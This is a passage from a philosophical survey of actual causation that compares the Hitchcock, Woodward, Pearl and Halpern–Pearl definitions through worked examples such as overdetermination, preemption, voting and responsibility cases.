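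Structural equations avoid this problem because one may hold fixed only the variables in the model, and the rock throwers' model has no variable for the distance between the rocks. But the modeller chose to leave that variable out, so much of Yablo's question about which facts are natural becomes a question about which variables a model should contain.

### Two shots at once

Holding actual values fixed does not help with symmetric overdetermination. Suppose two marksmen shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and either shot would have been fatal. A and B stand for the shots and D for the death, so A = 1, B = 1 and D = A or B.

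The only route from A to D is direct, so there are no intermediate variables to hold fixed. Setting A to 0 leaves D at 1 because B is still 1, so the route is inactive on Hitchcock's definition. Woodward's definition holds B at 1 because B is a direct cause of D that lies off the route, and D is again 1. The calculation for B is the same, so neither shot counts as a cause of the death on either definition.

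In Backup, Supervisor's variable had the actual value 0 because Trainee's shot had made Supervisor hold back. Here neither shot stops the other, so holding the actual values fixed preserves a second process that is enough to kill the prisoner. Suzy's throw would fail the test in the same way in a model that left out the hits and had only the equation BS = ST or BT.

Yablo's theory gives no firm answer when the two rocks strike together. The breaking depends on Suzy's throw if we hold fixed that Billy's rock does not hit the window alone. But the fact that Suzy's rock does not hit the window alone makes the need for her throw artificial, and the two facts are equally natural. Both throws are causes if "more natural" means "at least as natural", and neither is if it means "strictly more natural". Yablo regards this as an advantage, because people are undecided about such cases too.

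A small change to the firing squad creates a worse problem. Suppose that an officer orders both marksmen to fire, and that neither would have fired without the order. Let O stand for the order:

- O = 1
- A = O
- B = O
- D = A or B

Without the order the prisoner would have lived, so the order passes the but-for test. When we test the route O → A → D, B stays at 1 because it is intermediate and off the route. Setting O to 0 then gives A = 0 and D = 1, so this route is inactive, as is the one through B. AC gives the same result because B is also a direct cause of D, so neither definition counts the order as a cause of the death.

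Andreas and Günther write that whenever an effect depends on an event in a model, there is an active route between them. The case of the officer's order is a counterexample. Holding the second marksman's shot fixed isolates the first marksman's, as intended, but the order worked through both shots, and either alone was enough to cause the death. AC even counts the order as a cause of a newspaper's report of the death, because the report's only direct cause is the death, which leaves nothing to hold fixed.

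Hitchcock suggests in a footnote that we sometimes judge causation by a single route and sometimes by the net effect of all the routes. The order seems to be a cause by its net effect. Yablo's theory counts it as a cause because the theory allows us to hold nothing fixed. The other two definitions could also count it if they added a clause making plain dependence sufficient for causation.

That clause would not make either marksman's shot count as a cause, because the death does not depend on either shot alone. The death depends on the first shot only if we suppose that the second marksman did not fire, although he did. Hitchcock and Woodward each offer a weaker version of their definition that permits this supposition within limits.

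## When may a test use values that did not occur?

Suppose two arsonists each drop a lit match in different parts of a dry forest, and either match alone is enough to burn the forest down. Halpern and Pearl use the variables ML1 and ML2 for whether each match is lit, and FB for whether the forest burns down. Here ML1 = 1 and ML2 = 1, and the equation for the fire is FB = ML1 or ML2.

The equations have the same form as those for the two marksmen, so holding actual values fixed reveals no dependence on either match. But if we set ML2 to 0, contrary to fact, the forest burns when the first arsonist drops a match and survives otherwise, so the fire now depends on the first match. Halpern and Pearl call such a supposition a structural contingency. It overrides some of the equations but leaves the context unchanged.

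If both matches had been needed, the equation would have been FB = ML1 and ML2, and the fire would have depended on each match without any contingency. Halpern and Pearl want each match to count as a cause either way.

A test can't allow every contingency, because then every idle backup would be a cause. For example, the bottle's shattering depends on Billy's throw if we suppose that Suzy didn't throw, and the burning of the house depends on fire B if we suppose that nobody started fire A.

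### The redundancy range

Hitchcock lets us change variables off a route as long as this changes nothing on it. For a route from X to Z through Y1, ..., Yn, these can be any variables not on the route, whether or not they are intermediate between X and Z. A set of values for them is in their redundancy range for this route if setting them to those values would leave Y1, ..., Yn and Z at their actual values. Their own actual values are always in the range. Sometimes other values are too, which is how symmetric overdetermination arises.

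A route is weakly active if Z depends on X when we hold some set of off-route variables, possibly empty, at values within their redundancy range. For the direct route from ML1 to FB, the test goes like this:

1. Set ML2 to 0 and leave ML1 at 1. FB is still 1, so ML2 = 0 is in the redundancy range.
2. Keep ML2 at 0 and set ML1 to 0. FB is now 0, so the route is weakly active.

Each match therefore counts as a cause, and so does each marksman's shot. The weaker test also counts the officer's order to both marksmen as a cause. When we test the route through the first marksman, we can set the second marksman's shot to 0 without changing any value on that route, and the death then depends on the order.

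Billy's throw still fails the test. The shattering depends on his throw only if we stop Suzy's rock from hitting. But if Billy throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit, Billy's rock does, so BH becomes 1 instead of its actual value, 0. This contingency is outside the redundancy range because BH is on the path from Billy's throw to the shattering.

Hitchcock admits that the weaker test is "less intuitive and less well-motivated" than the original, and uses it only for cases that need it.

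Woodward's weaker definition, AC*, changes AC in much the same way. X and Y must still have their actual values x and y. We take a route from X to Y and fix the direct causes of Y that are off the route at some combination of values within their redundancy range, whereas AC allowed only their actual values. X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if an intervention on X then changes Y for at least one route and one such combination. AC* gives the same result for the arsonists, because the second match is a direct cause of the fire. It still has no way to change variables further back.

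### The HP definition, clause by clause

Halpern and Pearl published their first definition in 2001 and updated it in 2005. Both versions, known as the original and updated HP definitions, divide the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W. Z contains the candidate cause and the variables that carry its influence to the effect, and W contains the rest.

X stands for one or more variables whose actual values x are the candidate cause, and φ is the effect, which can be any combination of events built with "and", "or" and "not". The notation (M, u) ⊨ ψ means that ψ is true in model M and context u. In the original version, X = x is an actual cause of φ if these clauses hold:

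- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. The cause and the effect both actually occurred.
- AC2: There is a way to divide the endogenous variables into Z and W, with X in Z, and there are values x′ for X and w′ for W, that meet two conditions:
  - (a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w′]¬φ. If X had been x′ and W had been w′, the effect would not have occurred.
  - (b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w′, Z′ ← z*]φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for actual values. If X keeps its actual value while W is w′, the effect still occurs, and it still occurs if we also put any of the variables in Z back to their actual values.
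- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller set of the events in X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC2(a) is the but-for test under a contingency. If W is empty, it is the ordinary but-for test. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) proves that any single event that passes the ordinary test is a cause on all the HP definitions. The officer's order therefore counts as a cause without special treatment.

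AC2(b) limits which contingencies a test may use. The candidate cause must be enough to bring about the effect under the contingency, and the contingency must not interfere with the process by which the cause does so. Some variables in Z may change their values under the contingency, as long as the effect still occurs both with those changes and when any of the variables are set back to their actual values. If w′ consists entirely of actual values, AC2(b) holds automatically, because every variable then has its actual value. This is why Hitchcock's active routes needed no such clause.

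AC3 excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. If an arsonist dropped a match and sneezed, the two events together would satisfy AC1 and AC2, but dropping the match satisfies them by itself.

For the first arsonist, let Z contain ML1 and FB, let W contain ML2, and let w′ be 0. FB is 0 when both matches are unlit, so AC2(a) holds, and FB is 1 when only the first match is lit, so AC2(b) holds. The same calculation works for the second arsonist. AC3 rules out the two matches together as a cause, because each is a cause alone.

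"One arsonist or the other dropped a match" is not a candidate cause either, although the forest would have survived if neither had. Halpern and Pearl allow "and" but not "or" in causes. They assume that all the facts are known, so "A or B caused it" can only mean that A caused it or that B did.

### Putting Billy's miss back

The rock-throwing example shows why AC2(b) restores actual values. The equations were SH = ST, BH = (BT and not SH), and BS = (SH or BH). Both people throw, but only Suzy's rock hits.

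For Suzy's throw, put BT in W and set it to 0. If Suzy doesn't throw either, the bottle survives, so AC2(a) holds. If she does throw, her rock hits and the bottle shatters. Putting SH back to 1 or BH back to 0 makes no difference, so AC2(b) holds and her throw is a cause. (We could also have put BH in W at its actual value of 0, which is how the active route worked.)

For Billy's throw, put ST in W and set it to 0:

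| | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AC2(a): neither throws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AC2(b): Billy throws, nothing restored | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AC2(b): Billy throws, BH restored to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Billy's throw passes every row except the last. His rock did not actually hit the bottle (BH = 0), and when we restore that value, his throw no longer shatters the bottle. No other choice of W helps, because the shattering can depend on Billy's throw only if SH is 0, and restoring BH to 0 then always leaves the bottle intact.

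*A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (Fenton-Glynn 2016) explains AC2(b) as a test for a complete causal process. In its example, two mafia bosses each order a gunman to kill a police chief. Corleone's man, Sonny, gets there first and shoots, so Barzini's man, Turk, never fires. If Barzini gives his order and Sonny doesn't shoot, but Turk still doesn't fire, the chief lives. This shows that the process started by Barzini's order was never completed, so the order is not a cause.

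One might object that the equations for the rock throwers already contain the answer. They have Suzy's hit preventing Billy's, when it is really the broken bottle that leaves his rock with nothing to hit. Halpern and Pearl reply with a model that does not mention whose rock does what. Its variables record whether a rock hits the bottle at a given time (H1, H2) and whether the bottle is broken by then (BS1, BS2). Suzy throws at time 1 and Billy at time 2:

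- H1 = ST
- BS1 = H1
- H2 = BT and not BS1
- BS2 = BS1 or H2

Suzy's throw is a cause of BS2 = 1, again with BT set to 0. For BS2 to depend on Billy's throw, the bottle must still be whole after time 1, so BS1 must be 0. But nothing actually hit the bottle at time 2, so H2 was 0. If we restore H2 to that value, the bottle never breaks, and AC2(b) fails for Billy's throw.

In this model, Suzy's throw causes the bottle to be broken at time 2, although it would have been broken by then anyway. The throw also causes whatever follows from that, such as Joe being unable to drink from the bottle that night, which would have happened at the same time and in the same way without her. Unlike Lewis's theory of influence, the HP definition does not require any difference in when or how the effect occurred.

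### A loaded gun that nobody fired

The original AC2(b) turned out to be too permissive. Mark Hopkins and Pearl described a prisoner who dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots a different gun. In fact, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. If D stands for the death, then A = 1, B = 0, C = 1, and:

- D = (A and B) or C

C's shot is a cause, since the prisoner would have lived without it. Loading a gun that nobody fired is surely not a cause. But put B and C in W, and take the contingency in which B shoots and C doesn't:

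- AC2(a): With A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0, D = (0 and 1) or 0 = 0. The prisoner lives.
- Original AC2(b): With A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, D = (1 and 1) or 0 = 1. The prisoner dies. There is no variable between A and D to restore.

Both conditions hold, so on the original definition, A's loading the gun caused the death. The contingency removes C's shot, which might have hidden A's influence. But it also adds a shot that B never fired, and without that shot, A's loading the gun could not have contributed to the death.

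Halpern and Pearl therefore strengthened the clause in 2005:

- Updated AC2(b): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z*]φ for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

The effect must now survive when we make only some of the contingency's changes. Variables in W that we don't set follow their own equations. In this case, we can stop C from shooting and leave B alone:

- Updated AC2(b): With A = 1 and C = 0, B keeps its actual value of 0. Then D = (1 and 0) or 0 = 0. The prisoner lives.

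The condition fails, and no other contingency satisfies it. The death can depend on A only if C doesn't shoot, and that change alone saves the prisoner. The arsonists pass the stronger test because the forest burns when the first match is lit, whether or not we set the second to unlit.

The original definition also gives the right answer if we add one variable to the model. Let F be 1 if B fires a loaded gun, so that F = A and B, and D = F or C. F is actually 0, and when we restore that value in the contingency under the original AC2(b), the prisoner lives. The model without F has no such value to restore. The updated definition depends less on whether the modeller includes such a variable.

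### A vote counted by machine

Fenton-Glynn notes, citing the philosopher Brad Weslake, that the HP definition handles some counterexamples to the definitions of Pearl, Hitchcock and Woodward. A case from Halpern and Pearl's first paper shows how this can happen. Two people vote on a measure that needs only one vote to pass, and both vote for it. So far this is the arsonists again. Now add a machine that records the number of votes. V1 and V2 are the votes, R is the number recorded, and P is 1 if the measure passes:

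- R = V1 + V2
- P = 1 if R is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

In fact, V1 = V2 = 1, R = 2 and P = 1. Is the first vote a cause of the measure's passing?

On the HP definitions, the first vote is a cause of the measure passing. We put V2 in W and set it to 0. The measure then fails without the first vote, because R is 0, and passes with it, because R is 1. With the first vote, it also passes if we restore R to 2 or leave V2 at 1.

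The route from V1 through R to P is not weakly active. Setting V2 to 0 changes R from 2 to 1, and R is on the route, so V2 = 0 is outside the redundancy range. With V2 = 1, the measure passes whatever the first voter does. Under AC*, the first vote is also not a cause, but this is because the only direct cause of P is R, which is on the route. That leaves no variable to set, so V2 stays at 1 and changing V1 does not change P.

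This result may not bother someone who doubts that overdetermining events are causes. But Hitchcock's weaker test and AC* both count each vote as a cause if we leave the machine out and write P = V1 or V2, and it is hard to see why counting the votes should change that. Halpern and Pearl point out that a change in one variable can always produce some slight change in another, so they require only that the effect stay the same, not everything along the process.

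The definitions also disagree about the unfired gun. In the model without F, the only route from A to D is direct. If B shoots and C doesn't, D is still 1, so those values are in the redundancy range. D then depends on A, so the route is weakly active. A's loading the gun also passes AC*, because B and C are both direct causes of D. Hitchcock's weaker test and AC* therefore share the fault that led to the updated HP definition.

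| Candidate cause and effect | Weakly active route | AC* | Original HP | Updated HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One arsonist's match; the fire | cause | cause | cause | cause |
| Trainee's shot; the newspaper report | cause | not a cause | cause | cause |
| One of two votes; the measure's passing, with the machine in the model | not a cause | not a cause | cause | cause |
| Loading the unfired gun; the death | cause | cause | cause | not a cause |

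The second row is the extended version of Backup in which a newspaper reports Victim's death. AC* fails in this case, as AC did, because it can set only direct causes of the report.

Halpern compares the HP definitions with a variant that Hall calls the H-account, which also requires everything on the path to keep its actual value under the contingency. Loading the unfired gun passes the H-account, by the calculation just given for the weakly active route, but fails the updated AC2(b). Halpern writes that any cause on the H-account is also a cause on both the original and the updated HP definitions, but this example shows that the claim is wrong for the updated definition. Neither the H-account nor the updated AC2(b) is simply a stricter version of the other.

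### Pearl's causal beam

All the HP definitions grew out of an earlier idea of Pearl's, the causal beam, which he proposed in 1998 and revised in 2000. In outline, it works one variable at a time:

1. For each variable, find a set of parents whose actual values are enough to give the variable its actual value, whatever the other parents do. Pearl calls this sustenance.
2. Freeze the other parents, so that the variable responds only to the ones that sustain it.
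3. Apply the but-for test in the simplified model, which is the causal beam.

If the test succeeds with every frozen parent at its actual value, the candidate is an actual cause. If it succeeds only when some frozen parent is set to a value that did not occur, Pearl calls the candidate a contributory cause.

Each arsonist's match is a contributory cause of the fire. One lit match is enough for the fire whatever the other arsonist does, so we may freeze the second match. If we freeze it at its actual value, the fire occurs whether or not the first match is lit, so we have to freeze it at 0 to find any dependence. Suzy's throw is an actual cause. Her hit is enough to shatter the bottle, so we may freeze Billy's hit, and when we freeze it at its actual value of 0, the shattering depends on her throw.

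The original and updated HP definitions count all of these events as causes and drop Pearl's distinction. This is a drawback, because a match that makes a difference only under a false supposition seems to play a different causal role from Suzy's throw.

The causal beam definition fails on the voting machine example. Neither vote alone is enough to make the recorded number 2, so we may not freeze either of them. Removing one vote then reduces the number to 1, and the measure still passes, so on this definition nothing caused it to pass. Halpern and Pearl think the trouble is that what we freeze in a beam depends only on each variable and its parents, whereas in their definition the contingency depends on the particular cause and effect being tested.

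They do keep a version of sustenance as an optional extra clause:

- AC2(c): (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w″]φ for all settings w″ of W.

A strong cause is a cause that also guarantees the effect whatever values the variables in W take. Strong causation fits the trumping case, in which soldiers obey a major and ignore a sergeant who shouts the same order. Suppose that either officer can order an advance, order a retreat or say nothing, and that the soldiers follow the sergeant only if the major is silent. Halpern and Pearl count both orders as causes of the advance, because the sergeant's order makes a difference if the major says nothing. Only the major's order is a strong cause, because if the major had ordered a retreat, the soldiers would have retreated despite the sergeant's order to advance.

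Strong causation can depend on possibilities that seem irrelevant. Suppose each arsonist has a third option, which is to call the fire department, and a call from either would save the forest. Then neither match is a strong cause, because neither guarantees the fire if the other arsonist calls. Only the two matches together are a strong cause. But nobody called, and it would be strange if the mere possibility of a call changed what caused the fire.

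### Is a cause always a single event?

AC3 allows a cause to consist of several events, as long as none of them is superfluous. But Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz, and independently Hopkins, proved that under the original definition, every cause is a single event if the model has finitely many variables.

Halpern and Pearl repeated this result for the updated definition in 2005, but it does not carry over. As Halpern explains, a 2008 paper of his showed that an updated cause can need more than one event. An election with two scanners gives an example. A is 1 if a voter votes for a candidate, and B and C are 1 if the first and second scanners register the vote. The candidate wins if there is a vote, if both scanners register one (D), or if the first scanner registers a vote that nobody cast (E):

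- B = A
- C = A
- D = B and C
- E = B and not A
- Win = A or D or E

The voter votes for the candidate, so A, B, C, D and Win are all 1, and E is 0. We first test B = 1 and C = 1 together, with A set to 0. If neither scanner registers a vote, the candidate loses. If both do, D is 1 and the candidate wins, even with E put back to 0. So the pair satisfies AC2.

B = 1 alone is not a cause. The win can depend on B only if A is 0. If we change A to 0 and nothing else in W, the second scanner registers nothing, so D is 0. With E at its actual value of 0, the candidate loses even though B is 1, so the updated AC2(b) fails. C = 1 alone fails in a similar way, because the first scanner then registers nothing. The pair of B = 1 and C = 1 is therefore minimal, and it is a cause.

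The original definition gives a different result because it always makes all of a contingency's changes together. If we set A to 0, C to 1 and E to 0, the win depends on B, so B = 1 is a cause on its own, as is C = 1. The revision that handled the unfired gun example also removed the guarantee that every cause is a single assignment such as B = 1.

With infinitely many variables, even the original guarantee fails. Halpern and Pearl give an example in which an effect occurs if and only if infinitely many of the variables X0, X1, X2, ... equal 1, and all of them do. A finite set of the events Xi = 1 never makes a difference to the effect. An infinite set can, but so can the same set with one event removed, so no set is minimal and the effect has no cause. They suggest relaxing AC3 so that any infinite set of these events counts as a cause.

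### Suppositions that are too far-fetched

AC2(b) stops a contingency from interfering with the actual process, but not from introducing a threat that never existed. In an example from Halpern and Pearl, a factory machine severs Fred's finger. Surgeons sew it back on, and a month later it works perfectly. The accident did not cause the finger to work. But suppose we add to the model Larry, a loan shark who might have been waiting outside to cut off Fred's finger and throw it away. Larry wasn't there, but if he had been, the accident would have saved the finger, because Fred would have gone to hospital before Larry could reach him.

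Let FS be 1 if the machine severs the finger, LL be 1 if Larry is waiting, LC be 1 if he cuts off the finger, and FF be 1 if it works a month later:

- LC = LL and not FS
- FF = not LC

If we put LL in W and set it to 1, then without the accident Larry cuts off the finger and FF is 0. With the accident, LC is 0, as it actually was, and FF is 1, whether LL is 1 or 0. The accident therefore satisfies even the updated AC2(b) and counts as a cause of Fred's having a working finger. It also passes Hitchcock's weaker test, because Larry's presence does not change any value on the route as long as the accident happens. Hitchcock's later example of an antidote in coffee that nobody poisoned, known as bogus prevention, raises the same difficulty.

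In 2001, Halpern and Pearl suggested ranking possible situations by how surprising they would be and ignoring those above a chosen rank. In 2005, they replaced this with a list of allowable settings, which the modeller supplies along with the equations. If Larry's presence is pure fantasy, the modeller leaves that setting off the list, and the accident is no longer a cause. If loan sharks really wait outside the factory, Halpern and Pearl think it reasonable to say that the accident caused Fred to keep a working finger.

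This seems to match how we would judge the two situations, but it means the clauses do not settle which non-actual values a test may use. The modeller has to rule some out in advance, unless the test may hold variables only at their actual values, as in Halpern's 2015 definition.

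## What follows if only actual values may be held fixed?

In 2015, Halpern modified the HP definition so that a test may hold variables only at their actual values. The original and updated definitions count the factory accident as a cause of Fred's finger working because they let us suppose that Larry the loan shark was waiting outside. Under the modified definition, Larry stays absent, so the finger works with or without the accident, and the accident is not a cause.

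AC1 and AC3 stay as they were. If w* stands for the actual values of the variables in W, the new version of AC2 is:

- AC2(am): There is a set W of endogenous variables, and there are values x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*]¬φ. If X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values, the effect would not have occurred.

The "m" stands for "modified". Halpern bases the modification on how we argue about the rock throwers. To show that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, we point out that her rock hit it and his didn't. This argument relies on what actually happened, so Halpern lets variables be held fixed only at their actual values.

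Halpern calls the combination of W, w* and x′ a witness. It specifies which variables we hold fixed, at what values, and what we change the cause to. For Suzy's throw, we hold BH at 0 and change ST to 0, and the bottle doesn't shatter. For a but-for cause, W can be empty. Billy's throw has no witness, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever he does. Loading the gun that nobody fired has no witness either, because C's shot kills the prisoner anyway.

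The new definition doesn't need AC2(b), which checked that the cause still brings about the effect under the contingency. If we hold W and the cause at their actual values, every other variable also keeps its actual value, including the effect. AC1 already requires that the effect occurred, so the check would always pass.

### Causes with more than one part

In the example of the two arsonists, either match was enough to burn down the forest. If we change ML1 to 0, the second match still burns the forest, and holding ML2 at its actual value of 1 doesn't change that. So the first match alone is not a cause, and neither is the second. If we change both to 0, the forest survives. The pair is minimal because neither change is enough by itself, so ML1 = 1 and ML2 = 1 together are a cause of the fire. Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

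If the fire had needed both matches, each would have been a but-for cause, and so a cause by itself. The modified definition therefore distinguishes a fire that needs both matches from one that needs only one, while the original and updated definitions give the same causes for both fires. The modified definition also recovers some of Pearl's distinction between actual and contributory causes. When one match is enough, each match is a contributory cause under Pearl's causal beam definition and part of a cause under the modified definition.

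Under this definition, each match is a separate cause of the fire if both were needed, but the two together are a single cause if either would have been enough. This is because a cause is defined by what would have had to be different to prevent the fire, which is either match in the first case and both in the second.

Elections work the same way. Halpern's *Actual Causality* compares two elections in which eleven voters choose between candidates B and G by majority. In the first, B wins 11–0. If five voters had switched, B would still have won 6–5, but a sixth switch would have given G the victory. Any six votes therefore form a cause of B's victory. There are 462 such sets, and every vote belongs to some of them. In the second election, B wins 6–5. Changing any one of the six votes for B reverses the result, so each of them is a cause by itself.

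A vote for the loser can be a cause of the winner's victory on the older definitions. In an example from Jonathan Livengood, candidate A beats B by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate, C, gets none. Suppose that eight of A's voters had chosen C, making it 9–2–8. If one of B's voters had also chosen C, A and C would have tied at nine. A's victory then depends on that voter having chosen B, so the original and updated definitions count the vote for B as a cause of A's win. Without C on the ballot, they do not. On the modified definition, the votes for B are not even parts of a cause, with or without C. Any eight votes for A form a cause, because eight switches to B would have made it 9–10. (Halpern's paper puts the number at ten, which seems to be a slip.)

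### Degrees of responsibility

A vote in an 11–0 landslide seems to matter less than one in a 6–5 win. As Halpern (2018) explains in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Hana Chockler and Halpern measure this difference by giving each event a degree of responsibility, 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the effect depends on that event.

- In the 11–0 election, five other votes must change to make it 6–5, so k = 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.
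- In the 6–5 election, B's victory already depends on each vote for B, so k = 0 and each of those six voters has degree 1.

An event that is not a cause has degree 0. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first election and to 6 in the second, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

Halpern's survey adapts the measure to the modified definition. The degree becomes 1 divided by the number of variables in the smallest witness, counting both those we change and those we hold fixed. The results for the two elections stay the same, since we change six votes in one election and a single vote in the other, and hold nothing fixed. But the degree for Suzy's throw falls from 1 to 1/2. The first measure counts only variables that have to take new values, and no variable besides her throw has to, while the adapted measure also counts Billy's miss, which we have to hold fixed. It is hard to see why holding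 his miss fixed should halve her responsibility.

Responsibility is assessed with the facts known, but blame also depends on what the person knew or should have known. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which one. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1, and the others have 0. But each has degree of blame 1/10, the degree of responsibility each should have expected.

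Halpern uses blame to soften a verdict about pollution. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. The causes depend on how much pollutant it took to kill them:

| Amount needed | Modified definition | Original and updated definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | each company is a cause | each company is a cause |
| 80 kg | only A is a cause | A is a cause, and so is B if A could have dumped, say, 50 kg |
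| 50 kg | the two together are a cause | each company is a cause |

On the modified definition, B is a cause at 120 kilograms, neither a cause nor part of one at 80, and part of a cause at 50. The law would typically call B a contributing cause at 80 kilograms. Halpern replies that B still gets some blame in that case if B was unsure how much A would dump. That may be enough for assigning penalties, but it doesn't settle whether B's pollution helped to kill the fish.

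### How the three HP definitions are related

Halpern proves that if an event is part or all of a cause under the modified definition, it is a cause by itself under both the original and the updated definitions.

The arsonists show how the proof works. The two matches together are a modified cause. To show that the first match is an original cause, we treat the change to the second match as a contingency:

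1. With both matches unlit, the forest survives, so AC2(a) holds.
2. AC2(b) requires the forest to burn when only the first match is lit. Suppose it did not. Then changing the second match alone, with the first held at its actual value, would have saved the forest.
3. In that case the second match would have been a modified cause by itself, and the pair would not have been minimal. This contradicts what we started with, so AC2(b) holds.

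The same argument works for larger causes. It also covers the cases where AC2(b) restores actual values, because the modified definition allows those variables to be held fixed too. The updated definition requires checking what happens when only some of the contingency's changes are made. If those changes were enough to prevent the effect, they would again give a smaller cause under the modified definition.

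The converse is false. The philosopher Brad Weslake describes a lamp with three switches, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1. The lamp lights if at least two switches match. In his example, switch A is at 1, and B and C are at −1. The lamp is on because B and C match, and A seems irrelevant. But if B had been at 1, the lamp would have depended on A, since moving A to 0 would have left no two switches alike. The original and updated definitions therefore count A's position as a cause, while under the modified definition it is not even part of one.

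| Event and effect | Original HP | Updated HP | Modified HP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw; the shattering | cause | cause | cause |
| One arsonist's match; the fire | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| Fred's accident; the working finger | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| The odd switch; the lamp's being on | cause | cause | no part |
| A vote for B; A's 17–2–0 win | cause | cause | no part |
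| Loading the unfired gun; the death | cause | not a cause | no part |

Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, finds that if parts of causes count as causes, the modified and updated definitions disagree about only three of the examples in Halpern's paper: the lamp, the vote with a third candidate and the polluted river. In all three, Beckers agrees with the modified definition.

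Beckers also discusses a case where the stricter definition looks worse. Suppose that a gang leader and a gang member who copies everything the leader does shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot would have been fatal. Let X be the leader's shot and D the member's, with D = X, and let the victim die if X or D is 1. If the leader had not fired, the member would not have fired either, so X = 1 is a but-for cause of the death. Changing only the member's shot would not prevent the death, but changing both shots would. Since the leader's shot is already a cause alone, the pair is not minimal, and the member's shot is not even part of a cause. Yet it seems just as much an overdetermining cause as the leader's.

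The result changes if we give the leader's decision its own variable, on which both shots depend. The two shots together are then a cause, and each is part of it. The member's shot is the same in both models, yet whether it counts as part of a cause depends on this detail, which is a weakness of the definition.

### Freezing variables without choosing a route

The modified definition is close to Hitchcock's original test, which also holds variables only at their actual values. If a route is active, the off-route variables that Hitchcock's test holds fixed can serve as W, so the event at the start of the route is a modified cause. But an event can be a modified cause without any active route, because W can be any set of variables, while Hitchcock's test requires holding fixed every intermediate variable off the route.

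We can see this by adding to the case of the officer's order a third marksman, who will shoot only if no order comes. Let X be the order, A, B and C the three shots and Z the death. X = 1, and:

- A = X
- B = X
- C = not X
- Z = A or B or C

So A and B are 1, C is 0, and the prisoner dies. The table gives the result of changing X to 0:

| What we hold fixed | Who shoots | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | the third marksman | 1 |
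| B = 1 and C = 0 (route through A) | the second marksman | 1 |
| A = 1 and C = 0 (route through B) | the first marksman | 1 |
| A = 1 and B = 1 (route through C) | all three | 1 |
| C = 0 only | nobody | 0 |

No route is active, and the death does not plainly depend on the order. Adding a clause to Hitchcock's definition that makes plain dependence sufficient would therefore not help here, though it would handle the simpler case with two marksmen. The modified definition holds fixed only the fact that the third marksman did not shoot, and it counts the order as a cause. This seems right, because the order worked through two shots at once and also removed a backup. Hitchcock's weaker test gives the same verdict, but only by supposing that one of the other two marksmen did not shoot.

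### Can a cause be a conjunction?

It sounds odd to say that the two matches together caused the fire but that neither match did. In his survey, Halpern acknowledges that this seems inconsistent with ordinary usage and offers two replies.

One consequence is that what we ordinarily call a cause is a conjunct, or part, of a cause in the technical sense. This makes each arsonist's match a cause of the fire in the everyday sense, but it also brings back some results that the modified definition had avoided. Fred would have lost his finger if the accident had not happened and Larry had been waiting. Neither change is enough by itself, so the accident and Larry's absence together are a cause of the working finger. If we ordinarily call the parts causes, the accident is a cause again, and if we don't, neither match caused the fire. Halpern accepts that the case known as bogus prevention has similar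 parts and finds this not so unreasonable. He suggests that considerations of what is normal can exclude them, but that means adding something to the restriction to actual values, which does not exclude them itself.

The other reply is to treat "one match or the other was lit" as a but-for cause of the fire, since the forest would have survived if neither match had been lit. The HP definitions do not allow disjunctive causes. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, suggest reading "A or A′ is a cause" as "either A is a cause or A′ is a cause". That would be false of the matches on the modified definition, so this reply needs a different reading, on which the disjunction is itself the cause. The disjunction describes well what the fire depended on, but it leaves open whether a particular arsonist caused the fire.

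A modeller can also turn part of a cause into a cause by itself by adding variables. Halpern considers a fire where there is both lightning and a dropped match, either of which is enough to start it. Suppose we add three variables to record whether the fire came from the lightning alone, from the match alone, or from both. It actually came from both, so the first two variables are 0. If we hold them at 0 and remove the lightning, none of the three mechanisms produces a fire. The lightning is now a cause by itself, and so is the match. Halpern calls this a feature, because including the mechanisms in the model suggests that we care how the fire happened.

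But suppose we add only a variable for the match alone, B, with B = MD and not L, and say that the forest burns if L or B is 1. Then on all three HP definitions the lightning is a cause and the match is not even part of a cause. Halpern defends this too, on the grounds that such a model is meant only to show whether the lightning was responsible. But the rock-throwing example has the same equations, with Suzy's hit in place of the lightning and Billy's throw in place of the match, so the equations alone don't show whether the lightning started the fire before the match could or the modeller was just more interested in the lightning.

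Added variables also help in a case where Halpern thinks the modified definition goes wrong. Five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up (1) or stay by the campfire (0), under these rules:

1. If the first two agree, their choice wins.
2. If the last four agree and the first disagrees with them, the first person's choice wins.
3. Otherwise, the majority wins.

The first two vote for the round-up and the other three for the campfire, so they go on the round-up. Intuitively, the first two votes are the causes. The first is a but-for cause. The second is not, because if that person had switched, the last four would have agreed, and the group would have followed the first person's vote and still gone on the round-up. But if the second and third people had both switched, the campfire would have won by a majority. So their votes together are a cause, as are the second and fourth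 votes together, and the second and fifth. As Beckers points out, if each part of a cause counts as a cause, every vote caused the round-up, including the three against it.

Halpern solves this by adding a variable for each rule that records whether the rule applied and what outcome it favoured. We can then hold fixed that the second rule did not apply. If the second person had switched, the majority would have chosen the campfire, so the second vote becomes a cause by itself. The three votes against the round-up are no longer parts of any cause.

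### How hard is it to find the causes?

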